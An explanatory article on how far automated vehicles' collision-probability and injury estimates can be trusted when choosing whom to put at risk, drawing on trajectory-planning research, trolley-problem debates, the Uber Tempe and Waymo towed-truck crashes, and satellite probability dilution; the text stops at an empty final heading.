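# How far to trust an automated vehicle's estimates of collision and injury when it must choose whom to put at risk

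## What the vehicle calculates and why its certainty matters

An automated vehicle is a car or truck in which software does the steering, braking and accelerating for some or all of a trip. The planner, a part of that software, compares possible paths and selects the one the vehicle drives. Each path, called a trajectory, specifies the vehicle's position and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. Trajectories differ in comfort, travel time and whom they endanger. For example, a car that moves left to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic. Some engineers and philosophers therefore want the planner to weigh such dangers explicitly by estimating, for each nearby road user, how likely a collision is and how badly it would injure them. The choice of whom to put at risk then depends on those two estimates, and either can be wrong.

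### From sensor readings to a choice

The vehicle's estimates depend on several earlier steps. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) return raw readings many times a second. Detection software picks out the parts of those readings that probably belong to objects, and a classifier assigns each object a type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. A tracker links detections of the same object over time into a track, which gives the object's position, heading and speed. A prediction model then extends each track into the future. A useful prediction covers a range of possible positions and the probability of each, because nobody can say exactly where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The planner compares each candidate trajectory with these predictions and computes a collision probability, which is the system's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the trajectory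 ends in contact with a given road user.

A separate model supplies the harm value, which is the estimated injury if the collision happens, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tie that scale to the probability of an injury that crash researchers label MAIS3+, meaning that the person's worst injury counts as serious or above on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. They define risk as the product of the two estimates:

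$$\text{risk} = \text{collision probability} \times \text{harm value}$$

Under this definition, a 1-in-100 chance of a collision that is certain to cause serious injury carries the same risk as a collision that is certain to happen but has a 1-in-100 chance of causing serious injury.

Early mistakes affect every later calculation that depends on them. If the classifier labels a cyclist as a pedestrian, the prediction model will probably expect too low a speed and the harm model will start from the wrong kind of body and impact, so the collision probability and the estimated harm will both be wrong. Missing an object entirely is worse, because the planner in effect assigns it a collision probability of zero. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, describes a death of this kind in 2016, when a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a white truck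 that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. Geisslinger and colleagues list sources of uncertainty ranging from detection and localisation to control of the vehicle itself, but they model only the uncertainty in predicting where other road users will go and treat everything else as free of error.

### An invented example

A small error in the estimates can change the choice. In an example with invented numbers, a car is travelling at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h) when its sensors detect a pedestrian at the kerb who may step out. The planner has two options left. The car can brake in its lane, or it can brake and swerve away from the pedestrian towards a cyclist. Each option endangers only one of them, and the car's occupants are safe either way.

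| Manoeuvre | Person at risk | Collision probability | Harm value | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Brake and swerve | Cyclist | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.020 |

A planner that minimises risk will swerve, because swerving has the lower estimated risk. But if the cyclist's true collision probability is above 0.06, braking was the better choice, because at 0.06 the risk of swerving is 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.030, the same as the risk of braking. The planner therefore makes the wrong choice if its estimate of 0.04 is too low by more than two percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

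The same factor of 1.5 applies to each of the four inputs, so the ranking also reverses if the pedestrian's collision probability is really below 0.20 or the cyclist's harm value is really above 0.75. Smaller errors can together reverse the ranking because they multiply. If both of the cyclist's figures should have been 23 percent higher, their product exceeds 0.030. If all four inputs err in the direction that favours swerving, errors of about 11 percent each are enough.

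An error that affects both people equally doesn't change which of them is at greater risk. If the system overestimated the collision probability by a factor of two for both the pedestrian and the cyclist, their order would stay the same. Unequal errors can reverse the order, and there is good reason to expect them. The sensors may have a clear view of one person and only a partial view of the other, and because cyclists and pedestrians move differently, a model can predict one well and the other poorly. A shared error still matters when the planner compares either person's risk with something else, such as a fixed limit or the time a detour would add.

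### What a stated probability means

The pedestrian's 0.30 can rest on strong or weak evidence. The developers may have records of thousands of closely similar encounters, of which three in ten ended in contact. Or the pedestrian may be half hidden behind a van, in a kind of street for which the prediction model has little data, and 0.30 is just the model's output. In the first case the uncertainty is mostly aleatory, meaning that it comes from variation in the world, since some pedestrians step out and some don't. In the second, much of it is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, such as a poor measurement or an untested model. Better sensors and more data reduce epistemic uncertainty but do little to reduce aleatory uncertainty, such as whether a pedestrian who is still undecided will step out.

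Multiplying 0.30 by 0.10 gives 0.030 in both cases, but it seems wrong to act the same way in both. Where the doubt is epistemic, slowing down early may give the vehicle a better view and a more accurate estimate. If there is no time for that, it is at least worth considering how far off the 0.30 could be.

A system's probabilities can be taken at face value if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events occur. When a calibrated system assigns events a 10 percent probability, about one in ten of them happens. A system is overconfident if its estimates include less uncertainty than its errors justify, and underconfident if they include more.

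Calibration is easy to confuse with accuracy. Imagine 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, of which 10 end in a collision. A system that gives every encounter a collision probability of 0 is 99 percent accurate, but it is useless to a planner because it computes zero risk even for the ten people the car hits. A system that gives every encounter a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but it is also little help because its estimates don't distinguish the ten collisions from the other encounters. A planner needs probabilities that separate dangerous encounters from harmless ones and match how often collisions happen, and statisticians have scores that reward both.

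A single outcome cannot show whether a probability estimate was right. If the car in the invented example swerves, it will miss the cyclist 96 times in 100 when the true probability of hitting them is 0.04. It will still miss 93 times in 100 when the true probability is 0.07 and the car should have braked.

### From trolley cases to risk

For some years the ethical debate made little use of these calculations, because its cases involved no probabilities. The cases derive from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In it, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The standard dilemma in the automated-vehicle literature replaces the trolley with a car and the five people with pedestrians. The largest study of such dilemmas was the Moral Machine experiment of 2018, an online survey that collected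 almost 40 million judgments. Krügel (2024) points out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a dissertation that reviews this work, that participants always knew for certain who would die under either choice.

Krügel also observes that ethicists and engineers were working on different problems, and each group concentrated on one of the two factors in risk. Ethicists asked how to distribute harm once a crash is unavoidable, so they set the collision probability to 1 and argued about the harm value. Engineers tried to lower that probability and paid much less attention to whom a collision would hurt, or how badly.

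An early paper, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014), describes an automated vehicle on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The vehicle can steer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, hit the bus head-on, which is a moderate crash, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, but the bus has drifted so far that this is unlikely. If it doesn't correct, the result is an offset crash that is worse than the head-on one. The choice therefore depends on the chance that the bus corrects. If the offset crash is, say, twice as severe as the head-on crash, squeezing past has the lower expected severity only when that chance is above one half.

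Goodall writes the comparison as a sum over the possible outcomes *x* of a trajectory *X*, in which *s* is the severity of an outcome and *P* its probability given that trajectory:

$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

If each trajectory has only one possible collision, and severity is zero when there is none, the formula is collision probability multiplied by harm value. He calls this formula primitive. Just before it, he lists what the planner has to determine: the range of outcomes, their likelihoods, and its confidence in those estimates given the quality of the sensor data. The formula includes the outcomes and likelihoods but leaves out the confidence, and that omission bears directly on how far to trust its output.

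In 2016 the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued that reasoning about risks is "categorically different" from reasoning about known outcomes, so the trolley literature, which assumes known outcomes, is a poor guide to how cars should handle crashes. They also objected that trolley cases set aside legal and moral responsibility, which nobody can set aside after a real crash. Nyholm recalls that Goodall independently reached similar doubts and published them the same year. Goodall proposed risk management as an alternative. As Krügel describes this approach, the ethical question already arises in ordinary traffic, where a car's position in its lane or its distance from the vehicle ahead shifts small collision probabilities from one road user to another. Krügel also cites Google and Waymo patents in which the vehicle compares manoeuvres by their expected costs, including risks to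 other road users. Patents describe possible designs and are not evidence that any car on the road works that way.

Official advice has also taken this view. Geisslinger and colleagues report that *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), an independent expert group's recommendations for the European Commission, treats dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. As the collision probability of every option approaches 1, each risk approaches its harm value, so comparing risks amounts to comparing injuries.

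If collisions with the pedestrian and the cyclist were both certain, braking would have the lower expected harm, at 0.10 against 0.50 for swerving. Swerving has the lower expected harm in the original example only because a collision with the pedestrian is 7.5 times as likely as one with the cyclist, which outweighs its harm value being one fifth as large. The case for steering towards the cyclist therefore depends entirely on the estimated probabilities, which a trolley case leaves out.

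### Keeling's defence of trolley cases

Trolley cases may still be useful. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* reasonably argues that critics can't dismiss them just for being unrealistic, but must identify the difference that prevents a verdict about trolley cases from applying to real crashes. Nyholm and Smids did identify one, the presence of risk in real crashes. Keeling (2019) gives the most careful reply in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*.

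Keeling starts from the standard model of decisions under risk. There is a set of possible worlds, for instance one in which the pedestrian steps out and one in which she stays put. Each action leads to some outcome in each world. A utility function *u* gives the moral value of every outcome, and a credence function *cr* gives the vehicle's degree of belief in every world. The best-known rule then selects the action with the highest expected utility:

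$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here ω<sub>i</sub> is a world and x<sub>i</sub> is the outcome of the action in that world. If the utility of a collision is minus its harm value, and the utility of no collision is zero, this rule gives the same trajectory as minimising risk.

Keeling argues that trolley cases bear only on *u*. They are idealisations, like the ideal gas of physics, that isolate which properties of an outcome matter morally. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated vehicle could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving the crowd, or brake and let the crowd die. Most people would presumably allow it to brake, so the amount of harm cannot be all that matters, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it seems to matter too. The question of which properties matter is the same whether or not the outcomes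 are certain, and there is no point in computing expected utility before settling what utility is.

This answers the charge of irrelevance, and the invented example shows that the point matters in practice. The cyclist was in no danger until the car turned towards her. If that makes an injury to her more than 1.5 times as bad morally as the same injury to the pedestrian, the planner should brake even though every probability is correct. Trolley cases can help to decide whether there should be such a factor.

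Trolley cases cannot help set the vehicle's credences, *cr*. The model takes these as given, so a planner with badly calibrated credences can follow the rule faithfully and still hit the wrong person. Keeling does not claim otherwise. He grants that risky cases also raise the problem of how to reason across possible worlds, and that crash algorithms built directly on trolley cases presuppose knowledge that no vehicle is likely to have. His example is the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to choose the action under which the lowest individual chance of survival is highest. A vehicle that is unsure how many people are in the collision can hardly be sure of each person's chances. Nyholm returned to the dispute in 2023, setting aside Keeling's point about idealisation and accepting trolley cases as one method among several.

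Some evidence suggests that adding risk changes moral judgment less sharply than Nyholm and Smids supposed. Krügel and Matthias Uhl gave 1,011 people in the United States one trolley dilemma each, with stated probabilities. In the standard version, 92 percent would sacrifice the one person for the five. When the five had a 1 percent chance of escaping, 91 percent would. The share then fell gradually as their chance rose to 20, 50 and 80 percent, reaching 49 percent at the highest. With an 80 percent chance of escape, the expected number of deaths is one on either track, so judging by expected deaths would produce a roughly even split. A further study replaced the trolley with a driverless car passing road workers and cut the accident probabilities to 1 percent or less, and the pattern of answers hardly changed.

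These results give some support to the idea that dilemmas are a limiting case of risk, since people's judgments seem to shift smoothly as outcomes become less certain. But the results concern what people find acceptable, which may not be what is right. The participants also received every probability as a known fact and were not asked what a car should do when a risk it estimates at 20 percent might really be 30 percent.

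## How the system estimates the chance of a collision

An automated vehicle has to compute the probability of a collision with each nearby road user on each candidate trajectory within a fraction of a second, whereas survey participants can take a probability as given. Each step of the computation depends on assumptions, and one can't tell from the resulting probability whether they hold.

### Predicting where someone will be

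The calculation starts from an object's class and its state, meaning its position, heading and speed. All later steps assume that the sensors detected the object and that its class is correct. Classifiers commonly produce a score for each possible class. If the software passes on only the most likely class, later steps treat an object rated 55 percent cyclist and 45 percent pedestrian as a cyclist and don't account for the uncertainty.

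The prediction model turns the class and state into a probability distribution over future positions. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network that outputs a bivariate normal distribution, a bell curve over the two dimensions of the road surface that peaks at the most likely position. The distribution is quick to compute with because five numbers define it: the two coordinates of the peak, the spread in each direction, and the correlation between the two directions.

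A single bell curve suits a car following its lane, but not a pedestrian deciding whether to cross. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that she is still at the kerb in two seconds and a 30 percent chance that she is 3 metres into the road. Her average position is 0.9 metres into the road, so a single bell curve fitted to these two futures peaks where she will almost never be. A mixture avoids this by adding two bell curves, one at each position, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) note in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* that predictions of human behaviour often have several peaks, and they designed their planner to accept a distribution of any shape.

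Engineers often model errors with a normal distribution because it allows an analytical solution. Kibalov and Shipitko (2020) note in *Safe Speed Control and Collision Probability Estimation Under Ego-Pose Uncertainty for Autonomous Vehicle* that real errors rarely follow this distribution.

### Adding up the overlap

The collision probability at a given moment is the share of the predicted distribution that lies where the two bodies would overlap. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, write it as an integral:

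$$P(\text{collision}) = \int_{A} p(\mathbf{y})\,d\mathbf{y}$$

Here **y** is the other vehicle's position and heading relative to the car, *p* is the predicted probability density of **y**, and *A* is the set of positions and headings at which the outlines of the two vehicles intersect. Heading matters because a vehicle at an angle to the road takes up more of its width. Speed does not appear in the formula because contact depends only on the vehicles' positions and headings, but the prediction model uses speed to predict them.

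A simplified case in one dimension shows how sensitive the estimated probability is to an error in the predicted distance. A car 1.8 metres wide passes a cyclist 0.6 metres wide, so they touch if their centre lines are less than 1.2 metres apart. The system predicts that the centre lines will be 3.0 metres apart as the car passes, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.6 metres. They touch only if the true distance is more than 1.8 metres, or three standard deviations, shorter than predicted, which has a probability of about 0.0013. If the predicted distance is 0.6 metres too large, a further error of only two standard deviations causes contact, and the true probability is about 0.023, or 17 times as high.

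The collision probability also depends on the shape of the error distribution. Suppose that 95 percent of predictions are slightly more accurate than stated, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the other 5 percent are much less accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.57 metres. The overall standard deviation is still 0.6 metres, but the collision probability is now about 0.006, more than four times the figure for a normal distribution. Nearly all of that probability comes from the few bad predictions. A developer who checked only the typical size of the errors would miss the difference, because most collision probabilities depend on the rare, large errors.

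Once the spread of the distribution is large compared with the area of overlap, widening the distribution further lowers the collision probability, an effect known as probability dilution.

### Independence and reaction

Tolksdorf and colleagues assume that errors in the other vehicle's position and heading are independent. This assumption is convenient but not quite true, because a car that drifts left is usually also pointing left. A follow-up, *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026), also treats the automated vehicle's own position and speed as known exactly.

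Kibalov and Shipitko's system allows for error in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. It keeps many possible positions, each with a weight, and shifts the planned path to start from each one. It then estimates the chance of a collision by adding up the weights of the positions whose path hits something on the map. In a test with a car-like robot at up to 4 metres per second, the robot slowed down near walls and narrow entrances when its position estimate was poor. The test covered only fixed obstacles. Uncertainty about the vehicle's own position matters less for moving obstacles, because the sensors measure where those obstacles are relative to the vehicle.

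Most methods compute a collision probability for each road user separately. To combine these probabilities, Geisslinger and colleagues assume that different collisions are independent. They use this assumption only for the automated vehicle's own total risk, which they compare with a maximum acceptable level. If two pedestrians each have a collision probability of 0.10, independence gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 that the car hits at least one of them. If they are walking together and will either both step out or both wait, the probability is 0.10. If at most one of them will step out, because the other will stay to hold the pushchair, it is 0.20. The expected number of people hit is 0.20 in all three cases, so the connection between the pedestrians matters for a planner that limits the chance of any collision, but not for one that adds up individual risks.

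The methods of de Groot and Tolksdorf also keep the prediction fixed while the planner compares trajectories, so they assume that other road users will do the same thing whatever the car does. If the car starts to merge, however, a driver behind it will probably brake, so a fixed prediction overestimates the danger of merging. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may decide to cross, in which case a fixed prediction underestimates the danger of slowing down. These errors differ between manoeuvres, so they can change which trajectory has the lowest estimated risk.

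### Combining moments in time

The integral gives a collision probability for one moment, but a trajectory lasts several seconds and the planner wants one number for all of it. De Groot and colleagues give the exact rule. If A<sub>k</sub> means that the car is clear of everyone at time step *k*, then over *N* steps

$$P(\text{no collision}) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} P(A_k \mid A_1,\dots,A_{k-1})$$

Each factor is the chance of being clear at one step, given that the car was clear at all earlier steps. The condition is there because a future in which the car has already hit the cyclist should not count a second time. These conditional probabilities are expensive to compute, so many planners combine the separate probabilities of each step in a simpler way. They can take the largest, add them all up, or multiply the chances of being clear as if the steps were independent. The choice makes a large difference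 when every step has a collision probability of 0.01:

| Rule | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Steps treated as independent | 0.096 | 0.63 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If the chance of contact is 0.01 at each of ten steps, the chance of a collision over all ten can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10. It is 0.01 if the same possible future leads to contact at every step, for example one in which a pedestrian walks into the lane and stays there. It is 0.10 if ten different futures each lead to contact at a different step. The figures for the individual steps are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

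The column for 100 steps covers the same few seconds, checked ten times as often. The danger is the same, but the sum has risen to 1.00 because it counts almost the same futures again at neighbouring steps. De Groot and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, as the number of steps grows, the sum increases without limit and the product rule's estimate approaches certainty, whatever the real probability is. Such overestimates may leave the planner with no acceptable trajectory, so that it stops the vehicle where it could have driven on safely.

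Geisslinger and colleagues multiply the collision probability by the harm value at each moment and keep the highest result, because the risks of colliding with the same person at different moments are not independent. This avoids counting the same possible collision more than once, and the result doesn't depend on how often the software checks. But any error from using the maximum makes the estimate too low, because the chance of hitting someone at some point is at least as high as the chance at the worst moment, and often higher.

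Using the maximum over time could decide who gets hurt in the earlier example of the pedestrian and the cyclist. The planner swerved because it gave the cyclist a collision probability of 0.04, and braking would have been better only above 0.06. Suppose 0.04 is the highest value during the swerve, and at another moment the probability is 0.03, from different possible futures. The total is then 0.07, so the car should have braked. If the danger to the pedestrian is concentrated in one moment, the same rule gives the right probability for her but too low a probability for the cyclist.

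A better solution is to draw complete futures from the prediction model, each containing a path for every road user, and count how many include a collision at any time. De Groot and colleagues' planner instead looks for a trajectory that avoids collisions in the sampled futures. The number of samples, fixed beforehand, determines an upper limit on the collision probability of the whole trajectory. They report a computing time of about ten milliseconds, compared with about a second for earlier methods that considered the whole trajectory. In simulations with pedestrians, their robot and car reached their goals faster than with planners that limit the probability at each step, and still met the specified limit. However, the guarantee applies to the distribution that the prediction model supplies, so drawing more samples does not help if the model leaves out the possibility that someone crosses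 the road.

### Faster calculation, and what the tests compared

Monte Carlo sampling is the simplest way to compute the overlap at one moment. The software draws thousands of random positions and headings from the predicted distribution, checks each for contact, and reports the share that collide. This works for any vehicle shape and any distribution, but accuracy improves only with the square root of the number of samples. For a true probability of 0.04, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.006, and reducing that to 0.002 takes about 10,000 samples. The estimate also varies slightly between runs on the same scene, so a trajectory estimated to be just inside a safety limit can be estimated to be over it a moment later.

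Tolksdorf and colleagues replace the random samples with a fixed calculation. They cover the outline of each vehicle with overlapping circles, because it is easy to work out when two circles touch. For *N* circles along a vehicle of length *l* and width *w*, the radius is

$$r = \sqrt{\left(\frac{l}{2N}\right)^2 + \frac{w^2}{4}}$$

Covering a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide with a single circle requires a diameter of about 4.8 metres, which is far wider than the car. With three circles, the diameter falls to about 2.3 metres. Because the circles always cover the whole vehicle, the method can overestimate the overlap but never underestimates it, apart from small numerical errors. The software does most of the geometry before it knows where the other vehicle is. On a laptop, 10,000 Monte Carlo samples took more than 20 times as long as this method.

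The researchers tested accuracy in three simulated scenes: two cars colliding at an intersection, two cars passing through an intersection one after the other, and two cars meeting on a straight road. They compared the estimates with a Monte Carlo estimate from a million samples, which they call the ground truth. Three circles per vehicle were enough in all three scenes. With two circles, the estimate for the straight road peaked about ten percentage points higher than with three.

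That is a sensible test of the integration, but both methods started from the same predicted distribution. The researchers centred that distribution on the other vehicle's true position and chose a formula for how the errors grow with distance. So the results show that the circles reproduce the integral closely. They don't show whether a car that computes a collision probability of 0.04 in real traffic hits someone 4 times in 100, because the test involved no real predictions or collisions.

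Other recent work also concentrates on the calculation. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (2025) deals with overtaking in autonomous racing, where a single circle around each car overestimates the risk too much to be useful. Gauss-Legendre cubature approximates an integral from a small number of carefully chosen points. A non-homogeneous Poisson process describes events that occur at a changing rate λ(*t*), and the probability of at least one event over a manoeuvre is

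$$1 - \exp\left(-\int \lambda(t)\,dt\right)$$

Unlike a sum over time steps, this estimate never exceeds 1 and does not necessarily grow when the software checks more often. It is exact if λ is the rate of first contact among futures that have been free of collision so far, so the hard part is estimating that rate. *MoCCA* (2026) proposes an approximation with movable circles. Much of the research it cites concerns satellites and orbital debris, because satellite operators have long computed the overlap of two uncertain positions.

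In their 2026 follow-up, Tolksdorf and colleagues use the circles to estimate risk as well as collision probability. Each pair of circles can have its own severity function, so a front-to-side collision can be assigned a different severity from a front-to-rear one. The calculation still covers one moment at a time, which leaves open how to combine the results across moments.

### The Tempe crash

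The assumptions about detection and class come before any of these calculations, and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when one of them is wrong. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency usually called the NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data:

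| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
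| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. It then based its prediction on the typical goal of the new class. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that objects classed as "other", which had no assigned goal, would stay where they were. The software could use observed speed to predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian.

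By the time the system predicted that she would be in the car's path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber's design allowed. In that situation the software held back all braking for one second, so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. The driver had been looking down, where her phone was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. When the delay ended, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

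Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with that system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The first assumption to fail was that the system had classified her correctly, and losing her tracking history made the mistake much worse. The NTSB's timeline contains no collision probabilities, but we can estimate them roughly. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every class the system assigned her came with a predicted path that missed the car, so the computed probability would have been close to zero. Considering several classes at once would not have helped unless one of them came with a path across the road, because a weighted average of near-zero probabilities is still near zero.

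The data used for the prediction contained a better warning. The software had repeatedly changed its classification of the object within a few seconds, and the detected positions kept getting closer to the car's lane while the software predicted that the object would stay still or travel along the road. Comparing each prediction with the next measurement could have shown that the model did not fit the object's motion.

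Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software and reported that the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking with more than 4 seconds left. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash its engineers already understood, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a situation they hadn't anticipated.

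### The towed pickup truck

Waymo's cars made a different kind of prediction error in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight ahead in the central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

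Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator that February, covers 444 vehicles. It states that their software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a towed vehicle that stays at an angle to the vehicle towing it. The field for the cause reads "not reported", but Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the truck it was towing. Waymo had updated its whole fleet before it published the post.

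Waymo attributes the collisions to prediction and does not mention a failure to detect the truck. Most likely, the model predicted the pickup's path from its heading, which works for almost every vehicle but not for one being dragged. The assumption that vehicles move independently would also have failed, because the tow truck determined the pickup's path. Waymo hasn't explained its model in enough detail to confirm either point.

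The company published no collision probability for either encounter. If the software expected the pickup to move out of the lane, its estimate would have stayed low until contact, and a more exact integral would not have corrected the mistaken prediction. As in Tempe, the mismatch between predicted and observed motion was a possible warning, since the truck stayed at the same angle and kept travelling in a direction its heading did not suggest.

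Good average performance would not have revealed the problem either. Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver by the time of the recall, and it called this configuration exceptionally rare. A system could be well calibrated over all those miles and still be wrong every time it met a truck towed this way. Every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, as the second collision shows.

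## Why greater uncertainty can lower the computed risk

The software in the Tempe and Phoenix crashes relied on wrong predictions. Making predictions less definite, by spreading each road user's probability over a wider area, guards against such errors only up to a point. At first it raises the collision probability of a trajectory that passes near someone, so the planner keeps further away. With more spreading, the collision probability falls again, and a person whom the system can barely locate appears safe. This is the probability dilution mentioned earlier, and most of the research on it concerns satellites.

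### How the probability rises and falls

When two satellites are due to pass close to each other, their operators have to decide whether to move one of them. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain what happens to the computed collision probability as tracking data get worse. In the simplest case, the satellites are estimated to miss each other by a distance *D*, their combined radius is *R*, and the error in their relative position has the same standard deviation *S* in both directions of a plane. If *R* is small compared with *S*, the probability density hardly changes across the target. The collision probability is then roughly that density multiplied by the target's area, πR²:

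$$p \approx \frac{R^2}{2S^2}\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2S^2}\right)$$

The exponential rises with *S*, because larger errors can more easily close the gap. The fraction in front of it falls, because the same total probability now covers a larger area. With *R* = 1 metre and *D* = 5 metres, the exponential dominates at first and the fraction later:

| Position uncertainty *S* | Collision probability |
|---|---|
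| 2 m | 0.0055 |
| 3.5 m | 0.015 |
| 10 m | 0.0044 |
| 50 m | 0.0002 |

The computed collision probability peaks at *S* = *D*/√2, about 0.7 times the estimated miss distance. When *S* is 50 metres, the operator has almost no idea where the other object is and computes a probability of 1 in 5,000.

If the best estimate is a direct hit, *D* is zero and any increase in *S* lowers the probability. When *S* is ten times *R*, the probability can't exceed 0.5 percent whatever the tracking data are, so the operator is always at least 99.5 percent confident that the satellites will miss. Balch and colleagues note that ratios of *S* to *R* above ten are normal in orbit, where satellites are metres across and position errors are hundreds of metres.

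On the road, the standard deviation is much smaller relative to the distance at which the two objects touch. In the earlier example of a car passing a cyclist, it was 0.6 metres, half that distance. As the standard deviation grows, the collision probability rises to a peak of 0.19 at 2.9 metres. A car's estimate of the position of a cyclist right beside it should rarely be that uncertain, but its prediction of where a half-hidden pedestrian will be in three seconds easily could be.

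### Variation and ignorance

Balch and colleagues accept the arithmetic and ask what the uncertainty represents. They imagine two satellites that would certainly collide, except that one has a faulty thruster that pushes it in a random direction. This uncertainty is aleatory, and a stronger push really does make the satellites safer because it makes a miss more likely. Recomputing the paths from worse tracking data can increase *S* just as much, but it doesn't move either satellite.

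Traffic predictions contain both aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, and the planner can't separate them once the model has merged them into one distribution. Suppose a car has two options left, each heading straight for the estimated position of a different pedestrian, and the harm values are equal. One pedestrian is in plain view, and the estimate of their position across the car's path has a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The other is half hidden, and the standard deviation is 2.4 metres. If contact means being within 1.2 metres, the collision probabilities are 0.95 and 0.38, so the planner steers towards the hidden pedestrian. If cars hit people in that situation 38 times in 100, this choice minimises expected harm. But if the developers widened the distribution as a safety margin, the car has steered towards the person the margin should have protected. Dilution can therefore distort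 the comparison between people even when both probabilities are far above any sensible safety limit and a planner that only checked a limit would reject both options.

### The false confidence theorem

The probabilities of a collision and of no collision must add up to 1. When poor data give little support to a collision, the remaining probability automatically goes to no collision, even if the data support that outcome no better. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence and prove that it also occurs in problems that don't involve satellites.

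The theorem covers methods that represent inferences about a fixed, unknown quantity as an ordinary probability density. For any degree of belief short of certainty and any frequency short of always, there is some false proposition to which the method will assign at least that much belief at least that often. The proof uses a region around the true value that is so small that it almost always receives very little probability. The proposition that the true value lies outside this region is false, but it almost always receives nearly all the probability.

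Such a region can be so small that the error doesn't matter in practice, as when a system wrongly doubts that a gap is exactly 2.000 metres. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, grants that some of the affected propositions are trivial and that the theorem shows only that they exist. But "no collision" does matter in practice, and it is badly affected in orbit because the target is tiny compared with the uncertainty. The problem is milder for cars, and its size has to be worked out case by case.

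As a safeguard, Balch and colleagues adopt a criterion from Martin and the statistician Chuanhai Liu. If Bel(*A*) is the degree of belief that a method derives from the data for a proposition *A*, then for every false *A* and every α between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(\text{Bel}(A) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

A method that meets this criterion gives 99 percent belief to a given false proposition at most 1 percent of the time. Ordinary probabilities can't meet it for every proposition. A method that does must let the beliefs in "collision" and "no collision" add up to less than 1, with the remainder assigned to neither.

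Their simpler, practical remedy is for the operator to draw a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen confidence, and to move a satellite whenever the regions overlap or come closer than the satellites' combined size. With regions of four standard deviations, the rule would miss at most 0.227 percent of the encounters that were going to end in a collision. Worse data make the regions larger, so the operator acts more cautiously. The guarantee assumes that the errors are normally distributed and unbiased, so it would not have helped Waymo's cars if, as seems likely, their model expected the towed pickup to travel in the wrong direction.

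### The price of caution

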